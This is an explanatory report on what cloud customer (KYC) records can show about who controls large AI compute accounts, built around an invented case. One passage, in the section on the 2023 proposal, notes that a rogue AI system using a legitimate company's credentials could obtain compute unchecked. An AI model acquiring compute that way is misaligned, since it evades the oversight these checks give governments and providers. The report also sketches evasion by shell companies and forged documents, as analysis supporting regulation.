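# What cloud customer records can and cannot show about who controls a large compute account

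## What a customer record is and what control of a compute account can mean

Developers of large AI models need thousands of specialised chips, and many rent them from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centres and sells remote access to their computers. The provider keeps a know-your-customer (KYC) record on each business customer, much as a bank does. The record holds the customer's identity, owners, payment details and stated business, along with the evidence the provider gathered to check them. The account holder is the company or person that the contract names as the customer.

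Governments are interested in these files because they want to know who controls large amounts of computing power, or "compute". How much a KYC record helps depends on what "control" means. Control of a rented cluster of chips can mean at least four things, and different people often hold the different kinds of control.

### How companies rent compute at scale

A small customer usually opens a self-service account by registering online and entering payment details, then starts machines from a web page. A large customer more often signs a reserved-capacity contract, under which the provider sets aside an agreed number of chips for an agreed period. AI training runs best on chips that are close together and share fast network links, so a large customer has to settle the chips' placement and networking as well as the price.

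In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) found it somewhat reassuring that orders big enough to train a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team. The provider therefore hears about the order early, and may already vet the customer to make sure it will be paid.

That assumption no longer always holds. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells reservations called Capacity Blocks through its ordinary web console and command line. When the product launched in November 2023, AWS (2023) offered Nvidia H100 chips for one to 14 days, in clusters of up to 64 instances (rented servers, here with eight chips each), or 512 chips. The longest reservation is now 182 days, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* gives a limit of 256 instances on any one date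 across all of an organisation's accounts, or 2,048 chips at eight per instance. The customer chooses dates and quantities, sees a price and pays AWS upfront. A provider can still run checks on orders placed this way, but a large order no longer guarantees a conversation with a salesperson, and payment in advance removes one commercial reason to examine the buyer closely.

### Why governments want to know who rents

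Interest in who controls large compute accounts comes largely from export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but for years those rules covered shipments of chips, not remote use. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that companies headquartered in China could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere, a practice targeted by a US rule of November 2026.

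Renting out chips also gives a government means of control that selling them does not. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, pointed out that nobody can recall a chip once it has left the country, whereas a provider can cut off a tenant at any moment and already meters the tenant's usage. They compared sales and rentals on control over the country, the end user (whoever finally directs or benefits from the computation) and the end use. They rated control over the end user as limited and control over the end use as nil for chips already sold, but rated both as possible for rented compute.

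Their case for the end use is weaker than their case for the end user. It relies on the provider seeing how much compute a customer uses, which indicates a project's size but not its purpose, since a weather model and a weapons simulation can use the same number of chip-hours.

A second motive, unrelated to China, is to identify the developers of the most capable AI models, who are among the biggest renters of compute. A government needs to know who these developers are before it can regulate them or trace responsibility after an accident.

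### An invented example: Company A

This report uses the following invented case throughout. Company A, incorporated in Singapore, reserves 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days in a Malaysian data centre. Its founder and an investment fund each own 30% of its shares, and a holding company, H, owns the remaining 40%. Ms P, who lives in Shenzhen, owns 60% of H.

Company A tells the provider that it will train a weather model. It gives administrator access to five of its engineers and one outside contractor. It then passes half of the capacity to company B, which has its headquarters in China.

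None of this need be improper. Start-ups have foreign investors, contractors run other firms' clusters, and companies sublet capacity that they cannot fill.

### Four senses of control

**Owning the company.** Shareholders can usually appoint and remove directors, and through them direct the company. No single shareholder has a majority of Company A. H holds the largest block of shares, and Ms P holds a majority of H, so she may have significant influence over Company A even if she has never seen the cluster. A company's beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it, through shares or by other means.

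**Authority to bind Company A.** The signature on the reservation contract commits Company A to pay and to follow the provider's terms. The signer's authority to do this comes from company law and the company's constitution, and it does not require owning shares. A hired chief executive has this authority, but the fund, which owns 30% of the shares, may well not.

**Holding the credentials.** A credential is a password, key, token or role that lets its holder act in the account. Six people have administrator credentials at Company A. Any of them can start and stop jobs, copy data out or create more logins. The provider's systems carry out requests made with a valid credential, whether a person or software presents it. The contractor is neither an owner nor an officer of the company, but has more practical power over the 1,000 chips day to day than Ms P and the fund combined.

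**Directing the workload.** A workload is a job that runs on the chips, such as training a model or answering users' requests. The kind of control regulators usually care about most is deciding which job to run, on what data and for whose benefit. Company B has this control over half of the cluster, or 500 chips. Its staff might have their own logins, or they might have no credentials and instead send instructions to Company A's engineers and receive the results.

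In a very small firm, one founder can hold all four kinds of control by owning the whole company, signing the contract, keeping the only password and writing the code. A record that identifies the founder then identifies the controller in every sense. As companies take on investors, staff, contractors and tenants, the four kinds of control pass to different people. This happens at about the size where companies begin to have large compute accounts.

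A KYC record bears directly on who owns a company and who has authority to bind it. Egan and Heim wanted the record to include the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, directors and senior managers, board members, governing documents and tax number. For key personnel and beneficial owners, they wanted names and aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity-document numbers. The provider would check all this against government registries. The list of directors and the governing documents help to show who may bind the company, and ownership filings help to show who owns it.

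The same list has no entry for the people who hold the passwords. The customer generally decides who gets access. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role cloud providers could play in AI regulation, describes a division of labour in which the provider secures the buildings, hardware and network while the customer sets its own access policies. Egan and Heim asked for a high-level statement of the workload's purpose and, where relevant, details of anyone who sublets the compute. The customer supplies these entries. A signed statement of this kind is an attestation, and the provider's file would contain the words "weather model" even if Company A never trained one.

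The record still supports inferences about the other two senses of control. If Company A's only business is weather forecasting and all its directors are meteorologists, the stated use becomes more plausible. But this is an inference about likely behaviour, and it fails when someone has set out to defeat it.

### Three layers of checking

The idea of knowing one's customer comes from banking. According to Egan and Heim, US law requires financial institutions to run a customer identification programme, assess risk, examine higher-risk customers more closely, identify and verify beneficial owners, monitor accounts continuously and report suspicious activity. These duties fall into three layers, each addressing a different question.

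| Layer | Question | What it could involve for Company A |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Who is the account holder? | Confirm in the Singapore register that the company exists and who its directors are; check the identity of the person who signs |
| Customer due diligence | Who stands behind the account holder, what is its business, and does the order fit? | Trace the shareholders through H; screen names against sanctions and export-control lists; ask why a weather-model developer needs 1,000 chips |
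| Monitoring of activity | Does the account's behaviour still match what the customer said? | Follow chip-hours, contract changes and broad patterns of use over the 90 days |

People use "KYC" for the first layer alone, for the first two, or for all three, which causes confusion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes KYC as a practice for verifying the "identity and intent" of clients, as if one procedure could do both. BlueDot Impact, which publishes introductions to AI safety, describes customer due diligence as gathering information about who uses a service and for what purpose. "Gathering" is more accurate than "verifying" because a provider can check a company's name against a public register but has no comparable record for checking a customer's intentions.

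*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) treats end-user verification (is this buyer legitimate?) and end-use verification (is the computing power going to a prohibited purpose?) as separate tasks with separate tools. It rates thorough KYC checks "Medium" for effectiveness. It rates comparing a customer's declared use with its known line of business "Low", because a sophisticated buyer can set up or acquire a front company whose business would justify the order. It also considers KYC checks on chip buyers suited to screening before export but not to continuous monitoring. The order of the ratings seems right, though they rest on two analysts' judgement rather than a trial.

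The third layer transfers least well from banks to data centres. A bank that monitors an account sees the payments it polices, but a cloud provider sees a customer's work only from the outside. *Governing Through the Cloud* reports that customers can fake much of their identifying information, such as names, billing addresses and internet addresses, but can hardly tamper with billing data on the type of hardware and hours of use, because the provider generates those figures itself. It adds that the provider typically cannot inspect the customer's code and data, by design. The most trustworthy data therefore shows how much compute an account consumed, but not who used it.

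Monitoring might show that activity on half of Company A's cluster is unlike a training run. That would give the provider good reason to ask a question, but it would not by itself identify Company B.

### The 2023 proposal to bring KYC to compute

Microsoft had already called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI when Egan and Heim proposed a detailed scheme in October 2023. At the time, US cloud providers had no duty to verify who their customers were before giving them access to advanced AI compute. Egan and Heim proposed requiring checks only for customers who reached a threshold of total computing operations, initially set around the amount used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4. Providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations, so they could tell when a customer was close to the threshold without looking at any code. Warnings would go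 out at, for instance, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and a customer that reached it without having passed the KYC process would lose access.

Above the threshold, the provider would keep the record described earlier, watch for changes in use, and report to the government any customer that matched an official "high-risk" profile. Unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than leading models normally need would each count towards that profile.

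Egan and Heim expected these checks to show officials which companies were working at the frontier of AI and to give early warning of sudden advances. The Commerce Department could refuse large-scale compute to companies on the Entity List, its list of parties that face special licence requirements, without restricting other Chinese customers. Later safety rules could be enforced through the same checks. In a footnote, they added that the checks should confirm that whoever obtains compute is a legitimate legal entity, so that a rogue AI system could not acquire it. But an AI system that used a real company's credentials would pass that test, because the company on file would be legitimate.

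They thought a compute scheme would impose a light burden because it would cover only a handful of customers at a few well-resourced providers. By comparison, financial-crime compliance cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022.

They also acknowledged that customers' statements about planned use "can be difficult to verify in practice", and they expected malicious actors to keep hiding behind shell companies and to split big projects into pieces below the threshold. Later accounts repeat the design and the concern about splitting projects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), for example, describes the chip-hour warnings and observes that a customer turned away by one provider can spread its work over several others.

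In their December 2023 comment, Heim and Egan backed a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure in the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed that October. In early 2024, the Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud providers.

Company A's case shows how much depends on the threshold. An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the number format common in AI training. At that rate, a thousand of them would perform about 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). That is about a thirteenth of 10<sup>26</sup>, and real jobs run well below the peak rate. Even with an American provider, the account would have stayed outside the full KYC process. Heim and Egan did recommend that the government collect regional totals for smaller rentals every six months. Company A's 1,000 chips would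 presumably have been counted in the total for Singapore, with no mention of Ms P or company B.

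## How a provider ties an account to a verified company

Suppose Company A's provider decides to check the order before it hands over 1,000 chips. So far it has only a form or a draft contract with a company's name on it. It needs to establish that the company exists, that the person it is dealing with is who he claims to be, and that he has the authority to commit the company to the contract. Each fact needs its own evidence, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

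### From application to open account

The provider first collects the company's name, registration number and address, the signer's name and contact details, and a means of payment. At this stage, the provider has not yet verified any of this information.

The provider then looks up Company A in Singapore's company register, which shows whether the company still exists and who its directors are. Staff should fetch the entry themselves, since an applicant can alter a certificate before sending it. But the register is public, so an impostor can copy Company A's number and address from it. The lookup therefore confirms that Company A exists, but not that the applicant has any connection to it.

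The provider next checks the person who signs. Suppose this is Mr T, who says he is Company A's chief executive. The provider asks for his passport and compares the photograph with his face, usually through a phone or laptop camera. If the check works, the provider knows it is dealing with Mr T, but it still has only his word that he works for Company A.

To find out whether Mr T may act for the company, the provider can look for his name among the directors in the register. A common name is weak evidence on its own, so a second detail, such as a date of birth, helps. If he isn't a director, the provider can ask for a board resolution or a power of attorney. An impostor could forge either document, so a careful provider confirms it with a director, using a telephone number or email address found independently of the application.

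Payment also links the account to the company. If the money comes from a bank account in Company A's name, the bank has had to identify Company A as its customer. This gives the provider a second check on the company's identity, though any mistake the bank made carries over. A card payment is weaker evidence, since it may show only that the card worked.

The provider also compares the names of the company, its directors and its known owners with sanctions and export-control lists. Common names produce false matches that staff have to resolve, and the comparison can miss names transliterated from another script. A clean result means that no name on file matched the lists that day, so it doesn't cover anyone whose name isn't on file.

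Finally, the provider stores the evidence with the date of each check. It repeats the checks from time to time because directors resign and owners change, but it does not repeat them when an engineer logs in.

### What each detail proves

The details differ a good deal in what they can establish, even when every check succeeds.

| Detail | What a successful check establishes | What it is merely consistent with |
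|---|---|---|
| Company name | A company of that name exists | The applicant represents it |
| Registration | The company had legal existence on the date of the check | It trades, employs people or needs the chips |
| Address | The company has registered the address or receives post there | Its staff, or the users of the chips, work there |
| Payment source | Someone able to use that account or card paid; a name match ties the account to the company | The company is spending its own money on its own project |
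| Email | The applicant can read messages sent to the address | The applicant has authority at the company whose domain appears in it |
| Telephone | Someone answers at the number | The number belongs to the company, unless the provider found it independently |
| IP address (the network address of a connection) | A connection reached the provider from that address | The user is in the country where the address is registered |

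Agreement among these details is good evidence that the customer is not an outsider using a real company's name. Such an outsider may know the registered address but probably can't pay from the company's bank account or answer its main telephone line. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the company itself wasn't created to deceive. Whoever sets up a shell company also sets up its email domain, telephone number and bank account, so the details agree in that case too.

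### The most detailed template: the 2024 proposal

The fullest official attempt to write these steps down is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule proposed in January 2024 by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department. The Bureau's main worry was that foreign hackers rented American servers for attacks and moved to new ones before investigators could trace them. The proposed rule covers "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software.

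The Bureau proposed identity checks with no compute threshold, whereas Egan and Heim had wanted to check only the few customers near a very high one. The checks would also apply to free trials and to services that deliver web content or hide a user's network address. Each American provider would have to write and follow a Customer Identification Program, a set of procedures suited to its size, products and risks.

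AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces the regulatory text. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to obtain:

- its name, including every other name under which it does business;
- its principal place of business, the country under whose law it exists, the names of its beneficial owners, and the locations from which it will use the service;
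- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and a telephone contact;
- the IP addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access.

The last item can't be collected before an account opens, because there are no administrative logins to record yet. In practice, the provider would have to keep adding to this part of the file. The text ties the addresses to "ongoing verification" of the customer's ownership or control of the account, which suggests the drafters intended this. Of everything on the list, this log comes closest to showing who operates an account, but it only records where connections came from and doesn't identify who made them.

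The minimum list omits several things that Egan and Heim wanted: a company registration number, a list of directors, a date of birth and a statement of what the customer will do with the compute. The Bureau left out national identity numbers after public comments persuaded it that checking them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. For Company A, the required file would name the company and its beneficial owners but would not mention a weather model.

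The text also does not include a check on the signer's authority in the ordinary process. It mentions signatories only for new company accounts that a provider considers risky enough to need more information, and only if the normal checks have failed or left doubts. A provider could therefore follow the minimum procedure, correctly identify Company A, and never ask whether Mr T has the authority to bind it.

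The provider would first have to separate foreign customers from American ones. The rule would not apply to an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners were "U.S. persons", a category that includes any company organised under American law and anyone located in the United States. A foreign group that formed a Delaware company would still be covered if the company had a foreign beneficial owner, but it might escape the rule if Americans appeared as the owners on paper. The proposed text would require providers to use reasonable diligence with anyone who claims to be a U.S. person, but it does not specify how.

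Company A's own order might fall outside the rule for a different reason. The Bureau proposed that an American provider's foreign subsidiary would not count as a US provider. If a local subsidiary ran the Malaysian data centre and contracted with Company A in its own name, the rule's duties would not apply to the subsidiary directly. They could still apply to it as a foreign reseller if it were passing on its parent's service.

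### What "reasonable belief" demands

Providers would have to verify foreign customers and beneficial owners through documents, other methods, or both. For example, a provider could examine a certificate of incorporation or a passport, or it could consult a registry or contact the customer independently. The rule would leave the choice to the provider, which would have to write down which documents it accepts and how it decides that they are valid.

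The test is whether the procedures let the provider form a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". The phrase comes almost word for word from banking. The identification programmes that Congress required of banks after the September 11, 2001 attacks have to support the same kind of belief (Mayer Brown, 2024).

If someone impersonating Company A produced an excellent forgery and the provider followed a sound procedure, the provider's belief would probably be reasonable enough to meet the standard, even though its record was false. The standard also covers only the customer's identity. A provider can have very strong grounds to believe that its customer is Company A without having any grounds for a belief about Company B, which uses half the chips.

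A provider's programme would have to set out what to do when the provider can't form the required belief about a customer's identity, including when to refuse an account, when to close one, and how to help a genuine customer who fails the check. It could also let a customer use an account while checks continued, perhaps with restricted permissions or closer monitoring. That seems a sensible compromise for a small web server, but a customer using 1,000 chips might complete weeks of computation before the provider decided, which could defeat much of the purpose of checking. The Bureau asked for comments on whether to allow any access before verification.

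The provider would have to keep the identifying information, a copy or description of each document it relied on, the methods and results of its other checks, and a record of how it resolved any substantive discrepancy. This last record is particularly useful to a later investigator because it shows what the provider noticed and why it went ahead. The provider would have to keep all of these for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

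The proposal is looser about keeping customer records current. Customers would have to tell the provider when they added beneficial owners, and the provider would have to re-check their information periodically, at intervals it chose according to risk. Each year the provider would certify to the Commerce Department that it had reviewed its programme, and report how many foreign customers' accounts remained unverified. The annual review would cover the programme and not each customer, so Company A's 90-day reservation could begin and end without the provider re-checking the company's information.

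American providers would also have to make sure that their foreign resellers ran programmes meeting the same core requirements. If a provider knew that a reseller had not fixed its failings, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. This would extend the duty to check customers to resellers, but the customers' files would stay with the reseller and the American provider would mainly hold the reseller's written procedures.

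The Commerce Department could exempt a provider from the identification rules if the provider ran a good enough programme for detecting and stopping abuse. Such an exemption makes sense for preventing hacking, because a provider that quickly catches malicious traffic may not need to know who sent it. It is less suited to finding out who controls large amounts of compute, because training a model produces no attack to detect.

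### Checking that the signer is a real person

The Bureau asked whether the final rule should refer to Special Publication 800-63, the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for federal agencies. NIST revised the guidelines in 2025. They explain identity proofing, the process of connecting an applicant to a real person.

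NIST divides the process into three parts. Resolution means collecting enough information, such as T's date of birth and passport number, to distinguish him from others who share his name. Validation means checking that the passport is genuine and its details are accurate, ideally against the issuer's records. Verification means confirming that the applicant is the person the passport describes, often by comparing a live image of his face with the passport photograph.

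Each part can succeed while another fails. A stolen passport resolves to one person and passes validation because it is a real document with accurate details. Only verification would reveal that someone else is holding it. An applicant's face will also match a forged passport if the forger used his photograph, so a good face match is worth little when validation was poor.

The guidelines also set three identity assurance levels. The first gives some assurance that the identity exists and belongs to the applicant. The second requires stronger evidence and more rigorous checks. At the third, a trained agent conducts a session with the applicant and collects a biometric, such as a facial image or fingerprint. These levels describe confidence in who a person is, so a signer who passed at the highest level would still need separate evidence of his authority to act for Company A.

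Remote checks can accept a false applicant or reject a genuine one, and a provider that tightens its settings to reduce false acceptances usually rejects more genuine applicants. Image generators have made false acceptances harder to prevent, because producing a convincing picture of a document or a face no longer takes much skill. NIST's 2025 revision added controls against forged images and video. Checking a document's details with its issuer also helps, since a convincing picture can show a passport that nobody issued.

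Errors of this kind are probably a smaller problem for large compute accounts than for consumer services. A provider might have only a few dozen customers this large, so it can call a director, hold a meeting, or send someone to the company's office, none of which depends on one camera image. A willing front man is harder to detect. If Mr T is a real director who signs on someone else's instructions, even an error-free identity check would not expose him, because his passport is genuine, his face matches and his authority is valid.

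### Self-service customers and contract customers

When the Commerce Department asked in 2021, it learned that cloud providers collected no uniform set of information before opening an account. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, providers usually required an email address and a payment method. These details show that someone can read a mailbox and use a card, but they need not identify a company.

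A large negotiated contract normally produces much more evidence of who the customer is. Someone signs it for a named company, the provider sends invoices to a billing department, and its engineers talk to the customer's engineers about how to lay out the cluster. Much of this evidence is hard to fake for long, because it comes from months of dealings with several people. But the provider gathers it to make sure that the customer pays and the cluster works, and a well-funded front company with competent engineers would satisfy the provider on both.

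Customers who make large reservations through a web console, such as the AWS Capacity Blocks described earlier, can skip those dealings. The 2024 proposal would have affected these accounts most, because it would have required the same minimum file however the customer placed the order.

### Where the proposal stood at the end of 2026

The proposal rested on two presidential orders, and only one of them has been revoked. President Trump's *Executive Order 13984*, signed on January 19, 2021, told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to verify foreign customers and keep records. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, the AI order mentioned earlier, added a duty to report foreign customers' training of certain large AI models and an explicit duty to make foreign resellers verify their customers.

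Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, as Gibson Dunn's *Two Weeks In* noted. The revocation removed the direct legal basis for the training reports and the reseller rules, but not for ordinary customer identification, which did not depend on that order. Some of the reseller duties might survive under the 2021 order, which covers foreign persons acting as a "lessee or sub-lessee" of cloud services, though a government relying on that phrase would have to defend its reading.

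The Commerce Department never seems to have used its remaining authority. AGORA still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted in March 2025, and there is no sign of a final version since. At the end of 2026, American cloud providers do not have to follow the rule, so its text is best read as a detailed model of what a duty could look like.

Export controls have also introduced customer checks. A licensing policy published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allowed some chip exports to China on several conditions, including that the recipient use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from accessing the chips remotely. That condition sets a standard of care rather than a list of fields like the one in the 2024 text.

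A broader rule followed, the one on remote use of chips mentioned earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced it, and it took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explained that, under the rule, exporters should obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers. The rule doesn't turn the 2024 proposal into law, but it gives the Malaysian data centre a strong commercial reason to keep a file on Company A, because its chip suppliers may ask about it.

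### Objections to mandatory collection

Providers objected first to the cost. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its proposal would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, a range too wide to be very useful. The low figure is based on about 25 affected providers. The high figure also includes all 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau counted as telecommunications resellers, though the Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that most of them probably don't resell cloud services.

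The Bureau estimated that collecting and verifying a new customer's information would take an operations manager about 20 minutes, at a cost of $39. That might be enough for a small company with one owner and a clear registry entry, but it wouldn't be enough for Company A, which has a holding company and a fund among its shareholders. The Bureau also assumed only 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year at each provider, which looks low for a large self-service cloud that would have to check foreign users of free trials.

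It answered the cost objection by allowing providers to design their own procedures, resellers to adopt a supplier's programme, and firms to apply for exemptions. It refused to exempt small providers as a class, on the grounds that attackers would then use them. A compute threshold like Egan and Heim's would answer the cost objection better, at least where the concern is AI training.

The second objection was about privacy. Commenters asked how the rule would fit with European and Californian data-protection law, and the Bureau answered that the information was either not protected by those laws or covered by exemptions. That answer is weak, particularly for a dated log of every administrator's connections, which could reveal people's working hours and travel. The proposed safeguards were more concrete. Providers would have to restrict the records to employees who needed them, protect them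 by encryption or similar means, and withhold them from outsiders except where the law allowed disclosure. Creating the file would still be a risk, because a thief who stole it would get names, addresses and payment details together.

Some commenters doubted that the rule would work, because capable attackers know how to avoid identity checks. The Bureau had no figures to answer them with, and acknowledged that it lacked the data to value the benefits precisely. Its best reply is that one stated purpose of the rule is to help law enforcement request records. Even a customer who gives a false identity leaves a payment, a telephone number and a series of connections that investigators can follow afterwards. That argument is stronger for hacking, where a victim reports the attack and starts the investigation. When a tenant conceals what it is using rented chips for, there may be no victim to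 complain, and the file may go unread until the two years have passed.

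## How the owners are traced and where the tracing stops

Singapore's company register lists Company A's three shareholders as the founder, the investment fund and H. Ms P is not listed, so the provider has to look up who owns H to find her. The provider then has to decide whether her share is big enough to matter, which depends on the rule it is applying.

### Two ways to be a beneficial owner

Most beneficial ownership laws use two tests, and a person who meets either is a beneficial owner. One is a share threshold, often 25%. US rules count a person who owns exactly 25%, while British and Singaporean rules require more than 25%.

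The other test is substantial control. The Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 US law, set up a federal database of company owners. Its regulations define substantial control broadly, to include senior officers, people who can appoint or remove senior officers or most of the board, and people with substantial influence over important decisions. A person can meet this test without owning shares. Mr T meets it by being Company A's chief executive.

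American banks apply a narrower version, which requires them to identify every person who owns at least 25% of a corporate customer, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. A bank could record the founder, who owns 30%, and Mr T, and consider its file on Company A complete without mentioning Ms P.

Ms P is not counted as an owner because her indirect stake in Company A is below the 25% threshold. The usual method multiplies the percentages down each chain of ownership and adds the results from separate chains. Ms P owns 60% of H, and H owns 40% of Company A, so her share is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, or 24%. If she also owned 3.4% of the investment fund, which owns 30% of Company A, she would gain another 0.034 × 0.30, or about 1%, and just pass the threshold.

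Multiplying the stakes gives Ms P's share of Company A's value but understates her voting power. Her majority in H normally lets her choose H's directors, who vote the whole 40% block. British law attributes to a person all the shares held by a company she majority-owns, so Ms P would count as holding 40%. Under the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, firms will generally multiply, but they must also count anyone who controls a company with a direct holding of 25% or more. A provider that promises to identify "25% owners" therefore has to choose a method, and that choice determines whether Ms P is included.

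It is harder to tell whether H's 40% gives it control of Company A. If everyone votes and a simple majority decides, any two of the three shareholders can outvote the third. Some major changes, such as rewriting the company's constitution, need three-quarters of the votes under Singapore law. No two shareholders have that many, so all three must agree. On paper, H therefore has no more voting power than the founder, who holds 30%.

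Any extra influence would have to come from arrangements that the share register doesn't record. A shareholders' agreement might let H appoint most of the board or veto the budget. The founder might have promised to vote with H, or H might have lent Company A the money for the chips. A provider will usually see documents about these arrangements only if it asks for them, and a customer may have ordinary commercial reasons to refuse.

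### One set of shares, five tests

Export law adds three more tests, which officials wrote for different purposes. The table applies all five to the same facts.

| Test | Result for Company A | Facts that could settle or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Does Ms P own 25%? | No by multiplication (24%); yes if the law attributes H's whole block to her (40%) | Which law applies; whether she has a stake in the fund |
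| Does Ms P have substantial control? | Unclear | Board seats, vetoes, voting agreements, loans |
| Do parties on US restricted lists own 50%? | No, since none of the owners is on a list | A new listing; a listed party behind H or the fund |
| Does Company A have an ultimate parent with its headquarters in China? | Probably not | Whether H controls Company A; where people actually run H |
| Does anyone in China have any direct or indirect ownership or control? | Yes | Whether Ms P still lives in Shenzhen |

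The **50% affiliate test** comes from the Affiliates Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in September 2025 and later suspended. It covers foreign companies in which parties on certain US lists own half or more. An owner who isn't on one of those lists doesn't count toward the 50%, regardless of the size of her stake or where she lives.

Suppose, though, that the United States put Ms P on a relevant sanctions list. The rule would cover H because she owns 60% of it. H's full 40% stake in Company A would then count, rather than 24% (60% of 40%), but the rule would not cover Company A because 40% is less than half. If another listed party owned most of the fund, the fund's 30% would count too, and the total of 70% would bring Company A under the rule.

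Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) explains that the US Treasury's sanctions office calls this a "light switch" principle, because each company in the chain is either fully covered or not covered at all. This can produce odd results. If a listed party owns 50% of one company, and that company owns 50% of another, both are covered, although the listed party's economic share of the second is only 25%. If the listed party instead owns 40% of a company directly and 49% of an intermediate company that owns the other 60%, its economic share is about 69%. Yet the Treasury would not treat that company as blocked, because the listed party owns less than 50% of the intermediate company, so only the 40% direct stake is counted. Davis Polk expected BIS to follow the same reasoning, though BIS had not repeated this second example in its own guidance.

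An ultimate parent is the company at the top of a corporate group. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced computing items to a company, wherever it is located, if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country that US rules place in group D:5. The requirement dates from November 2023.

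Ms P can't be Company A's ultimate parent because she isn't a company. H could be, but "parent" usually implies a majority holding or some other form of control, and H has only 40%. If the fund sold its shares to H, H would own 70% and would clearly be the parent. The provider would then need to know where H has its headquarters. A holding company may have a registered address in one country and a single director who makes every decision in another. If Ms P ran H from her office in Shenzhen, there would be a strong argument that its headquarters were in China. Likewise, if Company A's executives all worked in Shenzhen, the test could be met without tracing its shareholders.

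The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips applies a broader test. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that a data centre must screen its customers for "direct or indirect ownership or control" by anyone based in China, Macau or another D:5 country. BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Ms P lives in Shenzhen and indirectly owns 24% of Company A, so the company's ownership falls within this test.

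The quoted wording sets no minimum stake. Taken literally, it would require a yes for a large listed American company if one person in Shanghai held a single share, so providers will probably adopt a cut-off or record the size of each stake next to the answer. The licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. For Company A, the answer can therefore be yes on the ownership question and probably no on the licensing test, and a provider that records only one of the two misleads its chip supplier.

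Company B, the Chinese company that uses 500 of the chips, appears in none of these results. It owns no part of Company A, so even a perfect trace of Company A's shareholders would not reach it.

### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

Before September 2025, Entity List restrictions on a company applied to its branches and sales offices in the same country, but not automatically to "legally distinct" companies. A listed company could therefore set up a new foreign subsidiary that the restrictions did not cover until BIS discovered it and added it to the list by name. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extended the restrictions automatically to companies at least 50% owned by listed entities, the same threshold the Treasury had long used for sanctions.

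The rule adds together the stakes of different listed parties. In an example from BIS, one listed company owns 35% of a firm and another owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so the rule covers the firm and any foreign company in which that firm owns half. If the two listed owners face different restrictions, the firm is subject to the stricter set, even if those restrictions come from the owner with the 15% stake.

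The test does not cover control, so a listed party that owns 49% of a company and appoints its whole board does not trigger the rule, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) points out. BIS tried to limit this gap by treating significant minority stakes and overlapping board membership as red flags that call for further checks. Another red flag arises when a seller knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but can't find out how much. The seller would then have to work out the percentage, obtain a licence or identify an exception before going ahead. If H were on the Entity List, its 40% stake in Company A would lead to further checks but not to an automatic restriction.

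The US-China Business Council (USCBC, 2025), which represents American companies doing business in China, objected to the burden of the BIS rule. It argued that the Treasury's version works because the Treasury keeps one consolidated list and gathers its own intelligence on ownership. Under the BIS rule, companies would have to add up indirect stakes across several lists, in countries where little ownership information is public.

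The objection is fair, and BIS had conceded much of it. It warned in its own text that the government's screening list would no longer be complete and that checks would take longer for privately held companies. It suggested that commercial screening firms could help, and expected the rule to generate only 245 extra licence applications a year. That figure doesn't measure the cost well, because sellers have to investigate many customers to find the few that need a licence. Sellers would also face strict liability, so they could break the rule without knowing who owned their customers.

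None of this is currently in force. After a trade agreement between the United States and China, a notice in the Federal Register (2025) stayed the rule's amendments, including the new red flag about unknown percentages, for one year from November 10, 2025. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that on November 9, 2026, BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, without changing the rule or considering the comments on it. The restrictions will return after that date unless BIS acts again. In December 2026, a provider screening Company A for export purposes therefore applies the older standard, although the Treasury's separate 50% rule for sanctions remains in effect.

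### What a provider can check against

A careful provider starts by asking Company A for an ownership chart, which shows each shareholder, each shareholder's owners and the percentage each one holds. The chart is only the customer's own description, but the provider can use it to work out which records to look for. The provider then checks each link in the chart.

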